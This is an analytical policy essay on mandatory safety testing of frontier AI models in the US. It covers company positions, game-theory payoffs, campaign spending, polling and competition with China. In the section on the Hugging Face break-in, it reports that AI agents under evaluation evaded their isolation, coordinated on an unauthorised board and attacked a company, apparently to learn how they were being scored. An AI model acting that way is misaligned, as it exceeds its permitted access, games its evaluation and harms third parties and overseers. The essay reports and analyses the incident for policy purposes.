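The June blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a federal evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it found that Kestrel could break into corporate networks, Alder would have to publish the finding and its own response, but could then release Kestrel anyway. Khan concludes that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory". Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough to discipline a company over ordinary faults, but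 they do little about a catastrophe that has already happened.

Anthropic supported only transparency laws until 2026 but now asks for more. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by its chief executive, Amodei, argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Amodei thinks Mythos made the hacking risk clear, and he expects biological risks to follow. He now wants rules modelled on those for aircraft, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party and a government power to block or reverse an unsafe release.

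Anthropic's detailed framework is more cautious than the comparison with aircraft, which suggests approval before release. Its agency would act after finding a violation, when it could seek fines or a ban on the developer's further releases until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could seek limits on a model already in use. The framework also lets legislators begin with a lighter version.

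Meta has stayed much closer to voluntary arrangements, and for a time it did not take part even in those. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) cites a June New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal security reviews. Meta signed the White House accord in September.

| Organisation | What it has said or signed | Step on the ladder |
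|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mandatory CAISI tests and independent assessment for the largest developers, with no power to block a release | 4 |
| Anthropic | Mandatory independent testing, with options for government to block or reverse a release | 4, with part of 5 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A short public fact sheet, and a federal office that studies dangerous capabilities | 1 for testing, a light form of 2 for disclosure |
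| Meta | The September accord, with an outside auditor for company controls | 1 |
| Nvidia | The September accord; testing and quick fixes by companies | 1 |
| CCIA | One national standard, with its contents still open | Unclear |

The entries for Meta and Nvidia are inferences from what they have signed, and either company might accept more if Congress offered something in return. The companies' positions also overlap, since OpenAI signed the open-weights letter too, although Quartz (2026) describes a divide between champions of open weights, such as Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the two companies that want stricter oversight.

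It is easier for companies to support testing rules in principle than to endorse a particular bill. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the largest developers. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Trahan's office, quotes nine organisations in favour of the bill. Most are think tanks and advocacy groups, and none develops frontier models. TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" without endorsing the bill. A politician's press release is a poor guide to who opposes a bill, and Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI expected to support legislation that raised the safety bar, though he did not name a bill.

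### Why a careful company might want a law

A company that believes in testing can still have a reason to skip it. Suppose Alder has one rival, Rowan, also fictional, and each must decide whether to test its next model thoroughly. The table gives each company's payoff in points, with Alder's first. The points combine profit with the benefit of avoiding accidents that would hurt the whole industry.

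| | Rowan tests | Rowan skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Rowan, are each deciding whether to safety-test a model. If Rowan tests, Alder gets 3 points for testing and 4 for skipping, because skipping lets it reach customers first. If Rowan skips, Alder gets nothing for testing and 1 point for skipping. Skipping therefore gives Alder one more point whatever Rowan does, and Rowan faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both skip and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 if they had tested.

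An expected penalty of more than 1 point for skipping tests makes testing the better choice, whatever the rival does. If the expected penalty is 1.5 points, for example, a company that skips would get 2.5 points if its rival tests and minus 0.5 if its rival also skips, which is less than it would get by testing in either case.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the one-point advantage is worth the $0.57 billion from the earlier example, the fine must exceed $0.57 billion if the regulator catches every offender, and $2.2 billion if it catches one in four. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of $0.57 billion. An order that bars the next release until the developer complies could work better than a fine, because it threatens the sales the company hoped to gain by skipping testing.

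Companies' own policies suggest that they are tempted to relax their safeguards when rivals are less careful. OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival lacked safeguards, but the company promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception in case a less careful competitor produced a dangerous model.

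These clauses are evidence of how companies expect to behave under pressure, but they don't prove that any company has used the exception. There is also a respectable argument for them. If Rowan has already released a model that helps people make weapons, Alder may lose a good deal by holding back and prevent very little harm. This is the bottom-left or top-right corner of the table, where the careful company gets nothing.

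The dilemma depends on several assumptions. The first is that a company wins customers by skipping tests. A bank that buys software to guard its network might pay more for a model that CAISI has examined. If such customers made testing worth more than one extra point, Alder would test without a law. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent shows that some testing improves a product. The table therefore fits long tests with awkward results much better than a search for bugs that a company can fix in a day.

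The table also describes a single round, but real companies face the same choice with every new model. Suppose Rowan tests until Alder skips a test, then never tests again. If Alder skips, it gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 in every later one. If Alder values each round at least a third as much as the one before, it gains nothing overall by skipping. But Rowan has to notice that Alder skipped, and most test results are confidential. Alder may also think that a few months' lead now will decide the whole contest, so that later rounds matter little.

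Opponents of testing rules can dispute these payoffs. Joint testing is worth 3 points only if tests prevent enough harm to justify the delay. If tests mostly produce paperwork, joint testing might earn each company only half a point, and a penalty for not testing would force both into a worse result than if neither tested. The argument for a law therefore needs evidence that tests find real problems. CAISI and AISI have supplied that evidence for security faults, but not for every danger on their lists.

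Finally, the law must apply to both companies. If Rowan is abroad or below the size threshold, only Alder faces a penalty. Lehane and Amodei both want rules that cover every frontier developer in the United States, and both seek international cooperation.

### Do they want rules that burden their rivals?

The classic statement of this suspicion is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry often obtains regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. A rule can cost an established company money and still make it richer by keeping newcomers out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

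Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to AI early on. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that bad-faith actors had taken over legitimate calls for regulation to create favourable conditions for themselves. Huang made a similar accusation in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), saying, without naming anyone, that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

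OpenAI's record gives the critics some evidence. The company told California in 2025 that compliance costs hurt small teams more than large ones, and in 2026 it asked for more duties. It also indicated how heavy those duties can be when it said in a public post, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that similar costs could form a "moat" around established developers, but added that the protections might still be necessary.

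The details of the proposals fit this charge less well. A company that wanted to crush startups would ask for a threshold low enough to cover them, but both OpenAI and Anthropic want to exempt small developers. The rivals that would have to pay for tests include Google, Meta and xAI, which can all afford them. Anthropic's plan would also let an agency ask a court to stop Anthropic's own next release, which would be a strange request if the company only wanted to protect its sales.

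It helps Anthropic's case a little that the company was already calling for outside testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), long before it had $17 billion in quarterly revenue. This does not prove pure motives, since a small company can hope to become a large one, but it makes the proposal harder to explain as a recent plan to defend a dominant position. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to describe it that way.

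The two-firm table gives a different explanation for the same behaviour. A company that wants to test but fears losing customers during the delay gains from a rule that makes its competitors wait too. Its support for the rule is self-interested, but the public benefits if the tests work. Companies could try to agree on a common delay, but an agreement among competitors to hold back products could create antitrust problems. A statute avoids those problems and also covers companies that would never have joined.

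Capture is a greater danger when the tests are written than when regulators choose who must take them. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, using measurements they supply. Khan warns that a neutral law built on industry-written benchmarks is "in effect, an industry regime". Alder could benefit from such a law without excluding Rowan if the test was one that Kestrel was sure to pass.

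Existing laws show some of that influence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Stigler's theory predicts both weak rules like these and rules that keep newcomers out.

Opponents of testing rules also have interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that might one day have to comply, and Huang told Axios that free AI "should be great for chips". Since both sides have interests, motives are a poor way to choose between them, and the design of a rule offers better protection against self-interest. Khan would let companies contribute expertise, but the public body would have the final say over methods and would publish them for others to check. Anthropic suggests that officials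 rate the evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random, so that a company could not choose the most lenient one.

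## How do campaign money, public opinion and accidents affect the politics?

Large majorities of Americans say in polls that they want mandatory safety tests for AI, yet Congress has not required any. The standard explanation for this kind of failure comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a rule would cost a few companies a lot but benefit many citizens only a little each, the companies organise against it while most citizens do nothing.

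Suppose a testing law would cost five AI companies $200 million a year each and save each of 250 million adults $10 a year by preventing accidents. The country would gain, since the law would cost $1 billion a year and save $2.5 billion. But each company would have a reason to spend up to $200 million a year to stop it, while a citizen who gave up an afternoon to write to Congress would probably lose more than $10 worth of time. One letter is also very unlikely to change the result, and the citizen would get the $10 anyway if other people got the law passed.

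In 2026 a few rich donors organised against strict AI rules, which fits Olson's account. But another group of donors, including an AI company, organised on the other side and outspent them in one important race.

### Who paid for the campaigns

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) About $50 million of this helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans.

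The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Brockman's gift seems to conflict with OpenAI's later request for mandatory testing, although a single national law could include tests.

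Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, on condition that the group does not use it to influence elections. Anthropic (2026) said it gave the money partly to draw more attention to the debate. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). Even a restricted gift may indirectly help in elections if it pays for work that the group would otherwise have funded from unrestricted donations.

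Not all super PAC money opposed regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Olson accepted that one member of a large group might pay for a common cause if its own stake was big enough. Anthropic fits that description fairly well, because it would gain from a rule that makes its rivals test too. Even with its support, most citizens remain unorganised and depend on a company whose interests may differ from theirs.

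### The Bores race

The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's frontier AI law, ran in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of what the networks spent on all the primaries.

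Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Leading the Future kept one prominent author of AI rules out of Congress without gaining an opponent of those rules.

It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in this explanation, and Public First's $15 million is another plausible reason for the rise.

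A hostile campaign can still deter legislators. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of attacks in the next election, and may decide to work on housing instead. That decision would not appear in the election results. In at least one counterexample, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won a state Senate race after defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

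### The general election

The networks spent much less in the autumn. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. The table shows some of the closer contests, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending by Leading the Future's network | Spending by groups that want stronger rules | Result |
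|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | About $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including money from a pro-data-centre super PAC | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
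| Colorado, 8th district | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the industry's support and called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October, before these defeats, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

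Altman may be right, but these results are weak evidence either way. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans, including Public First's candidate in Florida, would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. The advertisements were also often about something other than AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that Leading the Future's Republican arm ran for Chris Gober, a Texas candidate. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, so votes for him are very weak evidence of what Texans think of AI rules.

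Win rates overstate how much super PACs change election results. Backing a certain winner gives a super PAC a good record, and perhaps a grateful member of Congress, without changing who sits in Congress. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that the outcome was never in doubt in 105 of the 171 contests where AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent money. White also found that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

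A better test of influence would compare how members voted on a testing bill with who funded their campaigns. In mid-September 2026, senators were still asking their leaders to hold a vote on such a bill.

### Lobbying

Lobbyists try to influence legislators who are already in office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In 2025, lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work, according to Bloomberg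 Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $7.5 million in about an hour. This supports the part of Olson's argument about cost. A company with billions at stake can keep a permanent staff in Washington for a very small share of its revenue, while a citizens' group has to raise every salary from donors.

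The totals do not show how much of this money opposes testing. American companies disclose one figure for all their lobbying and list the subjects, so Meta's total also covers subjects such as privacy and advertising. Anthropic's lobbyists may well be asking for a testing law. Lobbying also often targets details, such as the definition of a covered model, that matter a great deal to a company but don't show up in vote counts.

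### What voters say they want

Compulsory or independent testing is popular in every recent American poll in the table below. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) come from polling organisations. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) and a survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which appeared in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), come from groups that campaign for AI rules.

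| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026; 1,690 US adults | Independent review before deployment | 89% support |
| Verasight | Same | Federal power to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk" | 80% support |
| ARI | May 2026; Republican voters | A choice of mandatory testing, voluntary testing or none | 71% mandatory, 17% voluntary, 12% none |
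| AI Policy Institute | June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary review of the most capable models before release | Required, by nearly three to one |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% support |

Some of these questions make agreement easy. Verasight's published answers run from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and add up to 100% without a "not sure", so people with no opinion had to pick a side or skip the question. Before asking about government tests, the AI Policy Institute (2026) told respondents that the tests would check whether AI could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses", and few people will say they oppose checking for that.

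ARI's question is harder to dismiss, although ARI has an interest in the answer. Republican voters could choose voluntary testing, which is roughly current American policy, but only 17% did. Party differences are also small. In a University of Maryland survey, 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats supported government audits of AI programs already in use, with a duty to fix any problems, and overall support had hardly changed since 2024.

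The gap between the parties is wider on regulation in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 people in February and March whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. 77% of Democrats said too little, compared with 53% of Republicans. A third of all respondents were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, so many of them might not notice if a politician let them down on that point.

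Low trust is another weakness in public support for AI testing. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) cites an October poll in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, so even people who want testing may doubt that the government would run it well.

British polls show similar results, though the ones that asked most directly about new legal powers are older. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% of British adults said they would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. No evaluation can prove a system safe, so the figure shows a wish for caution more than support for a workable rule. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents and reported in March 2025 that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power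 to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

How much this matters to politicians depends on whether people vote on it. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of American voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. But people who call AI regulation urgent in a poll may still vote on other issues, such as food prices. In July, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

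Voters responded differently to data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, as Stan notes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win. Olson's reasoning can explain this too. A data centre imposes noise, water use and possibly higher electricity bills on a particular town, so its neighbours have a strong reason to organise and can easily find each other. The risks from a missing safety test are not concentrated on a particular community in this way.

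### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

An accident can partly make up for citizens' lack of organisation. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that new laws tend to pass during short "policy windows", when a problem has wide attention, somebody has a proposal ready, and politicians are willing to act.

American drug law is a good example. A bill to tighten drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In autumn 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned more than 100 people, because its maker had dissolved the drug in a toxic solvent without testing whether the mixture was safe. No law required such a test. By the following summer Congress had passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

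The AI industry had a serious accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI's setup was supposed to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than at stealing the answers.

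This finding weakens the incident as an argument for mandatory testing, because OpenAI was running a test when the escape happened, whereas the elixir's maker had skipped one. A law that only required more evaluations of hacking skill would create more opportunities for such escapes, unless it also required developers to isolate the agents properly and monitor them. The incident is a much better argument for rules on internal deployment and on how companies run their tests. OpenAI asked California for such rules in August.

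*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a letter in which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. The senators cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Other members promoted existing bills, including one for a human-operated "kill switch", and two representatives were founding a caucus that planned to work on a federal framework.

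Solender also links the new bipartisan efforts to public warnings in September from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, who said their own companies' products could threaten human existence. The warnings came two months after the break-in and only weeks before an election, which was poor timing for legislation.

In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and there were proposals, but the politicians who controlled the timetable did not want to act. Speaker Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election, and warned against smothering innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the bill's supporters would have needed many Republicans to defy the president. From the end of September, reluctant members could also cite the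 White House accord as an alternative to the bill.

The kind of damage probably mattered too. The 1937 poisonings killed people whom newspapers could name, many of them children, while the July incident harmed a technology company in a way that takes several paragraphs to explain.

It is too early to say that the accident had no effect. Congress took most of a year to pass the drug law after the poisonings, and by early December only about four and a half months had passed since the break-in. Before the election, Representative Ted Lieu privately suggested to fellow Democrats that they create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House, which they have since done.

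### Which harms should come first?

People want AI regulated for different reasons. Some fear a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a loss of control over AI systems. Others are more concerned about chatbots' effects on children, jobs, or a nearby data centre. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were concerned about losing jobs to AI and wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

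A pre-deployment test helps with only some of these problems. Evaluators can measure whether the fictional model Kestrel can break into a network. They would struggle to measure in a few weeks how a year of conversations with it affects a lonely teenager, and no test of the model would show how it will affect a town's water supply. A parent or a union might reasonably ask how a testing law would help them.

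Their aims can also conflict. Anthropic, which pays for much of the campaign for testing, says it wants America to keep its lead in AI. That requires a great many data centres, so the company seems very unlikely to finance a moratorium on building them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, emphasises protecting children online and keeping the states' power to regulate AI. A federal deal that required tests but displaced state laws might please people who worry mainly about catastrophe but harm those who rely on state laws to protect children.

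The campaigns showed some of this division. Public First supported several Republicans, including Singer in Florida, hoping to build support for safeguards in both parties. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, paid for the campaign against Buckhout in North Carolina.

The divisions can sometimes help. Lasher supported both frontier safety rules and a pause on data centres. A member of Congress who hears about AI from parents, unions and security experts has more reason to act than one who hears only from security experts. But Congress has limited time for votes. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. A party leader who wants to show voters action on AI can choose among them, and a bill about children or electricity prices is easier to explain on television than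 one about evaluating frontier models.

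## Does competition with China rule out mandatory testing?

Competition with China is a good reason to avoid a rule that stops American companies from training models or using them internally, but a much weaker reason to reject a short test before public release. American developers would lose some sales and a small part of their lead during a month's review. China also makes its own companies pass a government check, mostly of political content, before they offer a chatbot to the public.

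### The argument

In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson said the country "cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson was rejecting a halt to all development, which goes much further than mandatory testing, but others apply the same reasoning to milder measures. When the Trump administration limited the release of American models in June, RANE warned that such limits could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

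As a case against a testing law, the argument needs four premises:

1. Testing slows American developers.
2. China will not put a similar burden on its own developers.
3. The American lead is so small that the delay matters.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than releasing untested models.

### How much does a test slow a developer?

A developer can train a model and use it inside the company before releasing it to the public, and a rule that applies only to public release restricts neither. While CAISI examines the fictional model Kestrel, engineers at its developer, Alder, can still use Kestrel to write code and can start training its successor.

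Suppose Alder finishes a new model every six months, and each one must wait 30 days for a review. The first model comes out 30 days late. So does the second, because Alder still finished it on schedule, and so does the fifth, two years after the first. Alder's customers always get new models a month later than they otherwise would, but the delay does not grow.

It does grow if a release feeds research. Sales pay for computing power, and customers find faults and show developers which tasks a model is bad at. If Alder needs some of this before it can make progress on the next model, part of each review also delays that model. Let *f* be that part, as a share of the 30 days. The delay to the *n*th release is then:

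30 + 30 × *f* × (*n* − 1) days

| Share of each review that holds up the next model (*f*) | Delay to the first release | Delay to the fifth release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 30 days |
| 10% | 30 days | 42 days |
| 50% | 30 days | 90 days |
| All | 30 days | 150 days |

A large developer's *f* is probably near the top of the table, since the company has plenty of money and thousands of employees who can try out the model. A startup that needs revenue from one model to pay for the next would be further down. The calculation also assumes that reviews finish on time. If an understaffed agency takes 90 days, every figure in the table triples.

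A rule that covered internal use would delay companies far more. If Alder's engineers could not use Kestrel until it had passed, their research might have to wait for the whole review, as in the bottom row. This is a problem for supporters of testing, because a rule limited to public release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Requiring companies to isolate and monitor new models would address that danger with much less delay, since researchers would not have to wait for a test result.

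### What China requires

China regulates chatbots before their release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a government filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most general-purpose chatbots. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put batches of questions to the models.

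A technical standard from 2024 describes what the assessment should contain, and a national standard with much the same approach replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in services such as medicine. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must meet three targets:

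| What the developer tests | Target |
|---|---|
| Answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn from the bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

The third target is sensible, because a chatbot could otherwise pass the second by refusing everything.

None of these tests would measure whether Kestrel could break into a corporate network. Kestrel could pass with an excellent score by avoiding forbidden political subjects and answering ordinary questions politely. The 2024 standard does tell developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee published in 2024 and updated in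 2025, discusses them at more length but is voluntary.

China's leaders seem to worry about AI's risks to both political security and cybersecurity. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten the country's political and ideological security, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Chen also named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

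The second premise is therefore partly right. Chinese developers face a compulsory check that can delay a launch, and American developers do not. But the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't stop a company from using a dangerous model internally or offering it only abroad. Mandatory American tests for hacking or weapons skills would impose a burden that Chinese companies don't face at home.

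### How big is the American lead?

Estimates of the gap vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in reporting a small gap, though 3% would fit the downward trend.

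A percentage gap in benchmark scores does not show how many months behind the Chinese models are. If the best American scores rise by 2% a month, a 6% gap is about three months; at 1% a month, it is about six. Benchmarks also cover models that outsiders can use. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public, and a company with a model like that is further ahead than its published scores suggest.

More recent reporting points to a larger lead. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind", though he was defending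 his government's chip restrictions at the time.

A 30-day review uses up about a ninth of a nine-month lead and a third of a three-month lead, and losing a third is serious if customers switch quickly. But the review shortens only the lead in released products, because Alder still has Kestrel in the meantime, and so does the American government if it needs the model for defence.

The events of last summer are a rough test of the third premise. In June officials withdrew Fable for several weeks and got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. In July the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which surprised Silicon Valley. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the models the government had held back still led. By mid-September newer American models had pushed it to ninth, as ABC News reports.

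A delay of a few weeks did not give China the lead, even though the gap was close to its narrowest. But one summer can't settle the question, and rankings don't measure how many customers left. Withdrawing a model that companies already rely on probably damages trust more than a review they know about in advance.

Delaying American releases may also slow Chinese developers. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. A Chinese company cannot easily distil a model that is not yet public, so a later American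 release delays the copy. The gap would therefore shrink by less than the length of the review if most Chinese progress comes from copying, and by the full length if most of it is independent.

### Would losing the lead be worse?

The fourth premise is a judgement about values as much as facts. Bessent made the security case for it when he said American companies needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country that fell behind could be open to attacks on its networks that it did not understand, and it might have less say over international rules. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks with China about AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing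 AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

But a person can accept that losing the lead would be terrible and still support a test. Suppose losing it would be ten times as bad as a major accident with an untested model, and a 30-day review would raise the chance of losing it by 0.1 percentage points. The review is then worth having if it cuts the chance of the accident by more than one percentage point:

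10 × 0.1 = 1 percentage point

Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities. But the example does show that people who argue about how bad it would be to lose to China may be overlooking an equally important question, which is how much a particular test would change the chance of losing. A pause of several years could change it a great deal, while a month-long review that lets research continue would probably change it only a little.

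### When a rival is outside the law

Even a modest test can be unfair if only some companies have to take it. In the earlier two-company game, Alder and Rowan each got 1 point when both skipped testing and 3 points when both tested. Suppose Rowan is Chinese, and an American law imposes an expected penalty of 1.5 points on Alder alone.

When Rowan skips testing, Alder gets 0 points for testing and minus 0.5 for skipping, so Alder will test. Rowan faces no penalty and gets 4 points for skipping when Alder tests. The law has lowered Alder's score from 1 point to 0 and raised Rowan's from 1 to 4, so Alder's managers would be right to complain about China.

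The obvious remedy is to apply the rule to every model sold in the United States, wherever the developer is based. The European Union's AI Act similarly covers foreign companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market. If Rowan would lose more than 1 point by skipping the test, for example because it could no longer sell to American customers, both companies test and get 3 points each.

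The remedy is incomplete in two ways. Rowan may sell so little in the United States that it would lose less than a point if shut out. An American law also cannot make Rowan test the models it sells in Brazil or Indonesia, where it might still beat Alder by a month. A test shared by several large markets would fix much of this. The EU already has a version of such a test, and countries that rely on foreign models, such as Britain, would have a reason to join.

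Testing requirements are harder to enforce on downloadable models. Several of the strongest Chinese models, including Kimi K3, have open weights, so an American company can download them and run them on its own computers without paying or contacting the developer. There may be no sale for a regulator to block, and a fine can't be enforced if the developer has no office or income in the United States.

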